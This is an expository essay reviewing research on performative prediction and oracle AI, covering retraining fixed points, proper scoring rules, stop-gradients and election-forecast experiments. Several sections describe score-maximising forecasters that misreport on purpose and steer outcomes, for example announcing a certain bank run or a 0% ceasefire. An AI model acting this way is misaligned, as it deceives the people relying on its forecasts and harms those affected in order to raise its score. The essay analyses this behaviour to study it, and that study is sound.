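The model appears in this formula twice, because it makes the predictions and also influences the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model's average loss measured on the data that model produces. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this one produces.

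Institutions usually respond to shifting data by retraining their models. Repeated risk minimization is an idealised version of this, in which the model is refitted to the data from its last deployment. A model is stable if refitting leaves it unchanged.

The following example, which isn't from the paper, shows how far apart the two ideals can be. A festival publishes a forecast θ of its attendance, in thousands. A bigger forecast attracts more people, but many of the extra visitors come only if the weather is good. Average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ, and its variance is 0.25θ². With squared error as the loss,

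PR(θ) = (10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + 0.25θ² = 0.5θ² − 10θ + 100

The stable forecast equals average attendance, so θ = 10 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 20. Its risk, the expected squared error, is the variance of attendance, 100. The risk is lowest at θ = 10, where it is 50. Average attendance is then 15, so the optimal forecast is too low by 5,000 people on average.

Suppose that they begin with a forecast of 0 and retrain after each festival, with enough data to know the average exactly.

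| Times retrained | Forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 88.3 |
| Limit | 20 | 100 |

The organisers happen to reach the optimal forecast after one round, then move away from it by retraining. Each revision fits the previous festival better but makes the next one harder to predict.

In an example from the 2020 paper, the optimal model exaggerates instead. The example is a coin toss whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one choice of numbers, the stable model gives heads a probability of about 77%, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model gives 90%, although heads then comes up only 80% of the time. The exaggerated forecast is further from the true probability, but it makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict.

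### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness β is an upper bound on how much the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data move by one unit.

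If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. This is less than d, so retraining brings the two models closer together, and the result follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem.

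For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. For the probability of a bank run, this is the same as Banach's condition on the response function, so the theorem doesn't apply to the bank with three fixed points. It does apply to the festival, whose sensitivity is at most about 0.71 whatever the shape of the noise. There it guarantees that retraining converges to the forecast with twice the lowest possible risk.

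The researchers also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. The best model is −1 if the last outcome was positive and 1 if it was negative, so retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens however small ε is, because the loss has no curvature and a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other. Retraining can also alternate when the data is too sensitive to the model. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is always minus the forecast, a forecast of 1 leads to −1, then 1 again. And when D(θ) can jump, there may be no stable model, as with the central bank that steps in at 50%.

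To test the theorem, the group simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted a little and failed to converge when they adjusted a lot. The group also tested a version that takes one gradient step per round, for which the theorem requires a lower sensitivity. This version converged at the smaller sensitivities tested, even though none was low enough to meet the requirement, so the requirement isn't necessary for convergence. As in Armstrong's simulation, the researchers themselves specified the reaction to the predictions.

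### How bad a stable model can be

The 2020 paper shows that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the model's influence on the data is weak enough, retraining therefore ends up close to an optimal model.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that L is often too large for this bound to be useful. For the festival, if forecasts run from 0 to 20 and attendance is always one standard deviation above or below its average, the bound is 30, which is larger than the whole range of forecasts. The paper also proved that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin, even when retraining converges to it.

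Their proof uses an artificial loss, but the same thing can happen with an ordinary forecast. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p of a bank run, and depositors respond so that the actual probability is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 50%, and because the slope is less than 1, a newspaper that keeps retraining will approach it from any starting point. The expected quadratic penalty is 0.25 there and lower at every other forecast. It is lowest, at 0.10, when the newspaper announces 0% or 100%, which lead to runs with probability 10% and 90%. Retraining therefore leads to the worst available score, and the newspaper would score best by exaggerating in either direction.

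Miller and colleagues prove that, under a further condition on how the data respond, the performative risk is convex when the sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. Any local minimum is then a global one, so a search that keeps reducing the risk will find the optimum. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining still converges, but it may converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

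Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, whose ideas sound right only to the people who share them. They advise developers to anticipate how a model will affect the data instead of retraining until nothing changes. One of their methods estimates how different models change the data, then picks the model with the lowest predicted risk.

This repair is sensible for a lender whose model has a few parameters, but with a capable oracle it would be close to what the alignment researchers feared, because the system would model its influence on people and choose its forecast accordingly. In the bank example, it would have to choose between forecasting a probable rescue and forecasting a probable run, and its score would not favor either.

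### Two vocabularies for the same ideas

The terms of the two fields line up well, and both correspond to familiar ideas in game theory.

| Performative prediction | Debate about oracles | Game theory |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution map D(θ) | Response function f | The other side's reply |
| Performatively stable model | Self-confirming prediction | Nash equilibrium |
| Performatively optimal model | Forecast that scores best once its influence counts | Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader anticipates the reply |
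| Repeated risk minimization | Publishing what the last forecast produced | Each side answering the other's last move |

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson proved that a probability forecast scored by a strictly proper rule is performatively stable if and only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it is self-confirming. In general, though, a stable model only has to be the best of the models allowed. For example, if a newspaper must print one number for two different towns, the stable number may be wrong for both.

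The general definitions don't include the baseline outcome, because D(θ) always describes the world after someone deploys a model. Some applications do include it, such as the lending simulation, where applicants start from a base distribution of features and adjust them once they face a model.

"Performative Prediction" (2020) doesn't cite the alignment work. The reference list in its revised version of March 2021 has 42 entries, on subjects such as lending, predictive policing and the sociology of markets, but it includes neither the posts about oracles nor the economists' papers of 1954. The list gives no sign of borrowing from the posts, though the researchers may have read them.

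Alignment researchers later connected performative prediction to their own work. Treutlein and Hudson cite Armstrong and Demski as well as the 2020 paper, and they thank Alexander Pan for pointing them to the performative prediction literature. Both also co-wrote the 2023 paper on honest performative predictions, in which Oesterheld and colleagues cite the 2017 paper on oracles alongside the machine-learning work and describe their own setting as a special case of performative prediction. Machine-learning researchers usually take a loss as given and try to minimise it, while Oesterheld and colleagues ask which ways of scoring would make an honest forecast the best one.

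Research on performative prediction seems to have drawn little on the alignment debate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction but excludes non-scholarly sources, which would rule out most of the 2019 debate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites neither the alignment posts nor the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues.

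### Gradients that ignore influence

Repeated risk minimization fully refits the model each round, but neural networks learn by small gradient steps. Treutlein and Hudson asked where such steps lead when forecasts affect outcomes. Their answer depends on what they call a stop-gradient. The name comes from an instruction in training software that uses a value but treats it as a constant when calculating how changing the model would change the loss. Demski had discussed the idea in 2019.

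At a festival forecast of 15, average attendance is 17.5. If the calculation treats attendance as given, the slope of the squared error is 2 × (15 − 17.5) = −5, so training raises the forecast until it settles at 20. If the calculation also counts the forecast's effect on attendance, the slope of the same loss, now the performative risk, is θ − 10 = +5, so training lowers the forecast until it settles at 10.

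Ordinary online training treats the outcome as given. After each outcome, the algorithm calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored against it, without accounting for how that forecast would have changed the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson prove that for a single probability, small steps of this kind converge to a fixed point if they start near it and the slope of f there is below 1, the same condition as for the averaging newspaper. They also prove that a version of Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle, trained by gradient descent on its average past loss, can settle only at a fixed point.

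Other common methods do optimise through the influence. Policy gradient methods, widely used in reinforcement learning, try different outputs and make the ones that scored well more likely. If the festival tried forecasts of 14 and 16, the expected losses would be 58 and 68, so it would move towards 14 and eventually to 10. A system that learns a table of expected scores for each possible forecast and picks the best would also end up at 10.

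A search over training settings can bring the influence back, and Treutlein and Hudson describe it as a hidden way around a stop-gradient. Suppose engineers run several training set-ups and keep the one with the lowest total loss. Even if each used only gradients that ignore influence, the engineers would prefer one that steered attendance to one that settled at 20.

These results settle part of the 2019 dispute. Finnveden was right that online training can lead to self-confirming forecasts, whether or not the model recognises itself or searches for them. The results also fit the reply to Byrnes that gradient descent wouldn't search for the fixed point with the lowest error. Demski's mathematician had contrasted ordinary learning with reinforcement learning, and the two turn out to differ in what the gradient includes.

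Maxwell and Hubinger argued about what a trained network computes when it answers, and the question remains open. Treutlein and Hudson consider a model that has learned from historical data to match its forecasts to its beliefs, but whose beliefs now depend on the forecast it is about to make. They treat this as a game between two parts of the system. One part picks the forecast p that scores best given the belief q, and the other sets q to f(p). The game's only equilibria are fixed points. But they don't show that a real network would work this way or reach an equilibrium, and they warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective when it faces new questions.

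They think an oracle with a stop-gradient would be safer than one that optimises through its influence, because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose among fixed points by their scores. Which fixed point it reaches depends instead on its starting point and search method. In the original bank example, with fixed points at 10% and 90%, this removes the incentive to prefer either, but a system that happened to start high would still settle on 90% and make a run probable. Treutlein and Hudson say the safest oracles would make predictions only about things they can't influence.

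### When feedback is strong

Most convergence results cover only weak feedback. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) extended them to neural networks, which the 2020 theorem doesn't cover because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. Squared error is, however, strongly convex in a network's *predictions*. They assume that the data respond to those predictions, and prove that retraining then converges to a stable model, or to a small neighbourhood of one, if the response is weak enough. But they use a stricter measure of how much the data change, which becomes infinite if one model's forecasts make possible something that could never happen under another's. Their result therefore doesn't cover Armstrong's company owner if there was no chance of the new plan before a forecast suggested it.

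For strong feedback, the 2020 paper had shown only that one method can fail, which left open whether a better method could find a stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) give a mostly negative answer in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. The 2020 theorem requires ρ = εβ/γ to be less than 1. They prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete for values of ρ only slightly above 1, even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. Finding an approximately stable model is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, which is among the hardest problems in the class.

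One of their constructions shows why the threshold is so close to 1. It takes any difficult fixed-point problem, given by a map T, and invents a population that responds to a model x with

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where λ is small. A model is stable under this response exactly when T(x) = x, so finding a stable model solves the original problem. Yet the population mostly hands the model back unchanged, which keeps the sensitivity barely above 1. The catch is precision. A model that misses stability by a small amount misses the solution to the original problem by 1/λ times as much, so the closer ρ is to 1, the more exact an answer must be before finding it is hard. If ρ is even closer to 1 for a given precision, efficient algorithms do exist.

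The result concerns the worst case and models with many parameters. With one probability and a continuous response, a fixed point is easy to find by repeatedly halving the range and keeping the half where f(p) − p changes sign. But if an oracle published thousands of linked forecasts at once, there might be no known efficient way to find a fixed point, either for the oracle or for designers who wanted to check where its forecasts would settle.

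Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by allowing a mixture of models. They start from online algorithms with low regret, meaning that the total loss over many rounds is only slightly higher than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight for the same data. They run such an algorithm for T rounds and then, for each deployment, randomly pick one of the models it used. This mixture is stable up to an error equal to the regret divided by T, meaning that no single model would do better by more than that error on the data the mixture produces.

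The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond to a forecast, because a low-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model and then picks the worst possible data for it. Each round supplies a single observation rather than the average response to the model, but the differences tend to cancel out over many rounds. Ordinary gradient descent has this guarantee if the loss is convex and the models stay within a bounded set, and its error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

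The theorem covers discontinuous responses, such as the central bank's. If the newspaper in that example keeps printing the average of all past outcomes, the mixture of its forecasts becomes stable, although no single forecast is. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several forecasters who affect the same data and to populations that react to the full history of models. In these cases too, the comparison treats the data as fixed.

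They suggest that this explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean only loops where developers keep updating a model because another model always fits the latest data better. Armstrong's averaging oracle retrains on the whole history with squared error, so the theorem covers it as long as the noise is bounded. Even the runs that ended at −5, with every forecast 3 too high, count as stable, because no permitted forecast would have fitted better.

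### Stable outcomes and good outcomes

Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest performative risk, and they leave open what would make stable models optimal as well. An answer would matter to anyone who wants accurate forecasts, but it wouldn't tell them whether the outcome was good, because performative risk measures only loss, and a forecaster's loss can be low in a terrible world. Oesterheld and colleagues, who use fixed points as a standard of honesty for oracles, likewise say that fixed points aren't all one might care about. In their view, a very capable oracle ideally wouldn't think about how to influence the world at all, but if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

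Some machine-learning researchers want to use the influence of predictions, and others want to cancel it out. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Khosrowi criticizes both positions, arguing that using the influence lets values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility, while cancelling it may lose real benefits.

Two hospital examples in their review show that a model's accuracy is a poor measure of its benefit. One model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff follow up with those at high risk, and some stay well as a result, which makes their forecasts wrong. Another model predicts which patients will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the forecast looks right.

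If a hospital retrained both models on the results, it would have no reason to change the one that predicts deaths. It would revise the other, because its records would show that patients like these rarely come back. If staff then stopped following up with these patients, more of them would return.

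## What scoring rules reward when forecasts have effects

Retraining adjusts a forecast to the results of the last one. A more capable forecaster could work out beforehand how people would react to each possible forecast, then publish the one with the best expected score. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, asked what such a forecaster would report under a proper scoring rule, which gives honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts have no effects. They knew of no earlier work on whether an oracle would have an incentive to give self-confirming forecasts. The 2023 paper, which they wrote with Emery Cooper, extends the results from yes-or-no questions to questions with more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues treat a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is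 out, so an honest report is a fixed point. They assume that the forecaster knows the response function f and that the people who set the score don't.

### Accuracy and predictability

Suppose that a newspaper forecasts the chance that a candidate will win an election, and that some voters like to back a winner. Each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the candidate's real chance:

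f(p) = 0.8 + 0.25 (p − 0.8)

The only self-confirming forecast is 80%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is the squared error plus the uncertainty of the event, f(p)(1 − f(p)). At 80% the error is zero and the uncertainty is 0.16, so the penalty is 0.16. If the newspaper announces 95%, the candidate's chance rises to 83.75%. The squared error rises to 0.013, but the uncertainty falls to 0.136, so the penalty is 0.149, the lowest possible for any forecast. The newspaper therefore gets its best score by overstating the candidate's chances by 11 points, even though its influence is fairly weak and an exactly accurate forecast was available.

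Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld explain the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Someone who buys securities that pay $1 if a candidate wins, and stops buying when the price reaches p, reveals a belief that the candidate will win with probability p. But the trader now owns many securities and so wants the candidate to win. If buying a few more at too high a price makes a win more likely, the gain on the securities already owned may outweigh the small loss on the new ones.

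A forecaster's score gives it the same kind of stake. At 95%, the quadratic penalty is 0.0025 if the candidate wins and 0.9025 if the candidate loses. In general the difference is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, which is zero at 50% and grows towards either end. The forecaster should keep raising its report until the cost of extra inaccuracy equals the benefit of making the event likelier. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this happens where

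p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function. For the election, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.45, which gives the overstatement of 11 points.

The best report can also be an understatement. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a jam is forecast, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.25 (p − 0.8). The honest forecast is again 80%, but the best report is 75%, which draws in enough drivers to raise the chance of a jam to about 81%. In both cases the forecaster misreports in whichever direction makes the outcome more certain. One commenter on the 2022 post thought this might explain why people are systematically overconfident, if confidence helps them succeed.

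### The bank under the quadratic score

The incentive doesn't come from a quirk of the quadratic rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. A theorem by Gneiting and Raftery says that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it can be written as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and g is its slope. To find the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q, draw the straight line that touches the graph at p and read off its height at q. The line lies below the graph everywhere else, so a forecaster who can't affect q always loses by lying. But a graph that curves upwards must also rise towards at least one end. The property that punishes lies therefore also rewards a forecaster for making the event more certain, or for pushing it in one particular direction.

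Another commenter asked whether a rule could have a flat G, so that a forecaster would have no reason to prefer extreme probabilities. Such a rule couldn't be strictly proper, because if G is flat, g is zero and every report earns the same score, honest or not.

At a fixed point, the expected score is G(p). Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld prove that for any fixed point, either all higher fixed points or all lower ones score better. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best. Other strictly proper rules favor either higher or lower probabilities. With G(p) = p², for example, a higher fixed point always scores better, so 50% scores better than 10% even though it leaves the outcome much less certain.

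For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, therefore, no strictly proper rule makes 60% the best forecast. The paper uses a quadratic score equal to 1 minus twice the penalty above. The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas but don't appear in it.

| Forecast of a run | Actual probability of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
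| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of calm and panic both score 0.82. The forecaster can get the highest available score by announcing that a run is certain, which is inaccurate because the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding one. The best forecast on the calm side is about a 3% chance of a run, which scores only 0.844 because even a very reassuring newspaper leaves the actual chance at about 8%.

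The forecaster predicts panic here only because the middle fixed point is at 60%. If it were at 40%, the table would be reversed and the forecaster would announce that the bank was perfectly safe. So whether the forecaster ruins the bank or saves it depends on a detail of how depositors respond, and the harm to them has no effect on the choice.

The logarithmic rule gives an infinitely bad score if the forecaster calls a run certain and the run then doesn't happen. This makes the forecaster more cautious but doesn't change its preference. By the same kind of calculation, the forecaster's best report is about 97%, which makes the actual probability of a run about 94%.

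### When the best report is dishonest

The bank and the election are invented, so they don't show that dishonest reports are common. Oesterheld and colleagues first prove that no strictly proper rule escapes the problem. For every such rule S and every fixed point p\* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with p\* as its only fixed point for which some other report p′ scores better:

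S(p′, f(p′)) > S(p\*, f(p\*))

Their proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, so f(p) = p. Since G is strictly convex, some p′ scores better than p\* there. They then pull every outcome slightly towards p\*, using

f(p) = (1 − a)p + ap\*

where a is a small positive number. Now only p\* is a fixed point. But the score for announcing p′ changes gradually with a, so for a small enough pull it is still higher than the score for p\*. With p\* = 0.6 and a = 0.1, for instance, announcing 100% produces a true probability of 96% and a quadratic penalty of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast.

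The second theorem is about typical response functions. In it, f is drawn at random from a distribution over functions with two continuous derivatives. The value and slope of f at each forecast must have a joint probability density, with the same upper bound for every forecast, so no exact combination of the two has positive probability. If the scoring rule is also twice differentiable, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. The paper states a corresponding result for any number of outcomes.

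The reason is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no question. For a general rule, the condition for the best report becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

If the report is honest, the left-hand side is zero, so either f′(p) or g(p) must also be zero. The response function must therefore either be flat where it crosses the diagonal or cross it where the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, which is at 50% for the quadratic and logarithmic rules. Either would be a coincidence in a randomly drawn function.

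How much the theorem matters depends on whether the random draw resembles the questions people ask. Its conditions exclude a world in which many forecasts have no effect. For those forecasts, f is flat everywhere and honesty is best. The conditions also exclude responses that jump. A forecast that is wrong by a millionth of a percentage point counts as dishonest, so the theorem doesn't show that the errors are big enough to worry about.

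### How large the errors are

The same condition gives an upper bound on the error. If L is the steepest slope of f in either direction, the best report on a yes-or-no question satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × (the largest value of |g/g′|)

The last factor depends only on the scoring rule. It is 0.5 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22 for the logarithmic one. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most a quarter of a point, the forecaster will therefore misreport by at most 12.5 points under the quadratic rule and about 5.6 under the logarithmic rule. For several outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of the same form:

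‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ

Here p is the reported list of probabilities, and ‖p − f(p)‖ is the straight-line distance between it and the true list. ‖Df(p)‖ measures how strongly the outcome responds to small changes in the report, and γ measures how sharply G curves at p.

The researchers simulated forecasters who always give the report with the best expected score, to see how close typical errors come to the bounds. For yes-or-no questions, they used straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the location of the fixed point. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors reached the bounds. At higher slopes the largest errors were smaller, because f gets closer to the diagonal, where every forecast comes true.

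They also generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five possible outcomes and scored the reports with the quadratic rule. They abandoned 52 because the search for the best report took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the report and the truth averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A forecaster who overstates one outcome by 7 points and understates another by 7 is at a distance of 0.1. The researchers conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in their toy setting.

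The paper's regression line implies an average response strength of about 0.56, so in the direction where people were most responsive, a one-point change in the forecast typically moved the outcome by more than half a point. The size of the error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal chances for all five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the response (0.31). I wouldn't read the 5–10% as an estimate for real forecasts, since nobody chose the random functions to resemble how people react to news.

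### Rules that keep reports close to honest

The bound depends on g/g′, and for yes-or-no questions a designer can choose a rule that makes this ratio tiny. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every forecast, so setting K = L/ε keeps the error below ε.

The drawback is that the incentive for accuracy varies enormously with the true probability. With L = 0.5 and a maximum error of one percentage point, K is 50. A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues note that one might have to pay a person millions of dollars for accuracy in one case and a few cents in the other, and an AI trained this way may be much worse at predicting probabilities near one-half. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

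The exponential rule also doesn't remove the choice among fixed points. It always rewards making the event more likely, so in the bank example it would lead to a nearly honest forecast of about 90%, while its mirror image would lead to one of about 10%. A designer who knew that bank runs were bad could pick the mirror image, but someone would have to decide for each question which outcome is better.

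With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A two-outcome forecast can only be too high or too low, and a steep enough G penalizes both errors heavily. A three-outcome forecast can also be wrong along a contour on which G stays the same. The penalty for misreporting along a contour depends on how sharply it bends, and the researchers show that every strictly convex G has a contour with a fairly straight stretch. They then construct a response function in which moving the report along that stretch shifts the true probabilities towards higher values of G, and the forecaster gains more from this shift than it loses by misreporting.

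For small L, this proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 × L, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point when L is 0.1. So the theorem rules out a perfect fix, but some rule might still keep errors small enough for most purposes when forecasts have little influence.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove a more general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules. They also describe how to avoid this result by scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. With the quadratic rule, this would mean penalizing the forecaster by (p − f(p))² and leaving out the uncertainty of the event.

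Such an estimate requires at least two independent results of the same forecast. A single yes-or-no result isn't enough, because the expected value of any score based on it is a linear function of the true probability, and the squared gap is quadratic. Suppose that the newspaper publishes one forecast for two similar towns, whose banks suffer runs independently, each with probability f(p). Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. The penalty (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then has an expected value of (p − f(p))². This is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster is no longer rewarded for predictability. The method can't be used for a presidential election, which gives only one result. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a fixed point where runs are unlikely to one where they are likely.

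### Why one safe fixed point isn't enough

In 2019 the worry was that an oracle would settle on a forecast that makes itself true, and that this forecast might be terrible. One precaution is to consult the oracle only on questions with a single, harmless fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this as an option for a model that does report fixed points, but it fails for a forecaster that maximises its score. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld point out that such a forecaster would still try to manipulate the outcome, even if no forecast could confirm itself.

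One of the paper's proofs uses a response function that shows how far the best-scoring forecast can be from a self-confirming one. Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a ceasefire will hold. If the forecast is 0%, the ceasefire holds with probability 2.4%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that probability by 0.97 points until both reach 80%, and higher forecasts raise it no further. The only self-confirming forecast is 80%, and a newspaper that kept retraining on the results would slowly approach it from any starting point. But the expected quadratic penalty at 80% is 0.16. A forecast of 0% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.024. A forecaster that maximises its score would therefore announce 0%, cutting the ceasefire's chance of holding from 80% under the honest forecast to 2.4%.

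"Self-confirming" is too narrow a description of what such a forecaster may do, because it can give a forecast that doesn't come true exactly, as long as the gain in predictability outweighs the error. It might therefore aim for outcomes that aren't fixed points, and a designer who had checked every fixed point and found them all acceptable would still not know what to expect. Armstrong's simulation contained a small example of this, since its best legitimate forecast, −2.5, wasn't a fixed point either.

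Comparing past forecasts with results can expose a score-maximiser, but it won't reveal anything wrong with a self-confirming forecast, which is accurate. Candidates to whom the newspaper gave a 95% chance would win only 84% of the time, and somebody would presumably notice. But this check works worst where it matters most. In the ceasefire example, the forecast is wrong by only 2.4 points, because the forecaster's influence is so strong that almost anything it announces nearly comes true.

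Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld conclude that such oracles "essentially act like agents", because they try to shape the world. They share the earlier worry that the most predictable worlds may be deadly. The theorems support the narrower claim that the score rewards certainty about the questions it covers, so a forecaster asked about one bank gains nothing from making the weather or the next election predictable. The post concedes that a single yes-or-no forecast may not change the world much, but suggests that influence could build up over many forecasts, or over forecasts with many possible outcomes. An oracle that answered thousands of questions about the same society would gain from making much more of that society predictable.

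### Forecasters that know their own influence

All these results concern an expert that knows f and picks p to maximise S(p, f(p)). A trained model may neither know f nor choose p this way. Training it with a proper scoring rule doesn't make it maximise S(p, f(p)), because ordinary gradient updates treat the outcome as given and, if they converge, tend to lead to fixed points. The 2022 post acknowledges that the assumption that the oracle maximises its score may be inaccurate, and that it is unclear how far the post's figures apply to realistic systems.

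*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), which proposes competition between predictors as a remedy, describes how a model might come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it to. It might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either because engineers built it that way or because it learned to. Selection by engineers or economic competition might favour models whose forecasts make events more predictable. A model trained only on historical data might start to use its influence once it is deployed and detects that it has some. Finally, developers might build powerful models with methods that don't rely on gradients. Hudson doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are.

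A rough calculation suggests that weak influence would be hard to exploit by trial and error. In the election example, the dishonest forecast of 95% lowers the expected penalty by about 0.011. The penalty varies much more than that between elections, so a system that compared the average scores of the two forecasts would have to try each in about 1,300 elections before the difference was as large as the typical error in measuring it. The gain falls roughly with the square of the influence. If each point in the forecast moved the candidate's chance by a hundredth of a point instead of a quarter, the best report would be about 80.3%, and distinguishing it from 80% by the same method would take about 1.4 billion elections for each. A forecaster that already understood how voters respond could calculate the better report without any trials.

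## Measurements of forecasts that influence outcomes

How much these incentives matter in practice depends on how much real forecasts influence outcomes. Three questions need separate evidence. The first is whether published forecasts change outcomes, which researchers have studied with voters and search users. The second is whether training leads systems to take advantage of this, which they have studied mostly in small simulations. The third is whether people end up worse off, which has been debated more than measured.

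### Election forecasts and turnout

On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, because its model produced biased estimates from partial vote counts. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have been following the forecast, but they could also have misread the same partial counts, and the episode doesn't measure any effect on votes.

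Westwood and colleagues first ran a survey experiment with 4,151 people to find out how forecasts affect voters. Each person read about an invented Senate race in which they agreed with one of the candidates. Some saw that candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. With the margin of error used here, 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%. Across all the races, seeing the chance of winning made people about 7% more certain who would win.

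The second experiment was a game in which 1,171 people made 5,845 decisions about whether to vote. They started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. When the forecast moved 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 5.1. At 40 points from even odds, it fell by 6.9 percentage points.

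Westwood and colleagues found no detectable effect of the expected vote share, but their estimate was very imprecise because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60%. The estimated effect per point was 0.13, not much smaller than the 0.17 for the chance of winning.

Lower turnout doesn't change who wins if both sides lose the same proportion of their voters. In the game, a confident forecast discouraged voting about equally whether it favoured the player's own team or the other one. Westwood and colleagues suspect that real forecasts affect the two sides less equally. In the survey, seeing a candidate's chance of winning increased people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead, and in 2016 the websites that published such forecasts had a left-leaning audience.

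A rough calculation of our own, not the paper's, shows how much a lopsided effect could matter. Suppose two candidates have equal support and 60% of each side would normally vote. A forecast then gives candidate A a 70% chance, and only A's supporters react, with their turnout falling by the 3.4 points measured in the game. A now loses by an average of 2.9% of the votes cast. If the margin normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 6 points, A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 31%. A forecast 20 points above 50% has therefore lowered A's chance by 19 points, almost one-for-one. But every assumption makes the estimated effect larger, since all of A's supporters see the forecast, none of B's react to it, and people treat a real vote like a $1 purchase in a game.

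This effect also runs in the opposite direction to the earlier election example, where voters liked to back a winner. If confident forecasts keep the leader's supporters at home, the response function slopes downwards. It then has only one self-confirming forecast, and there is no risk that a forecaster will settle on a landslide it created itself.

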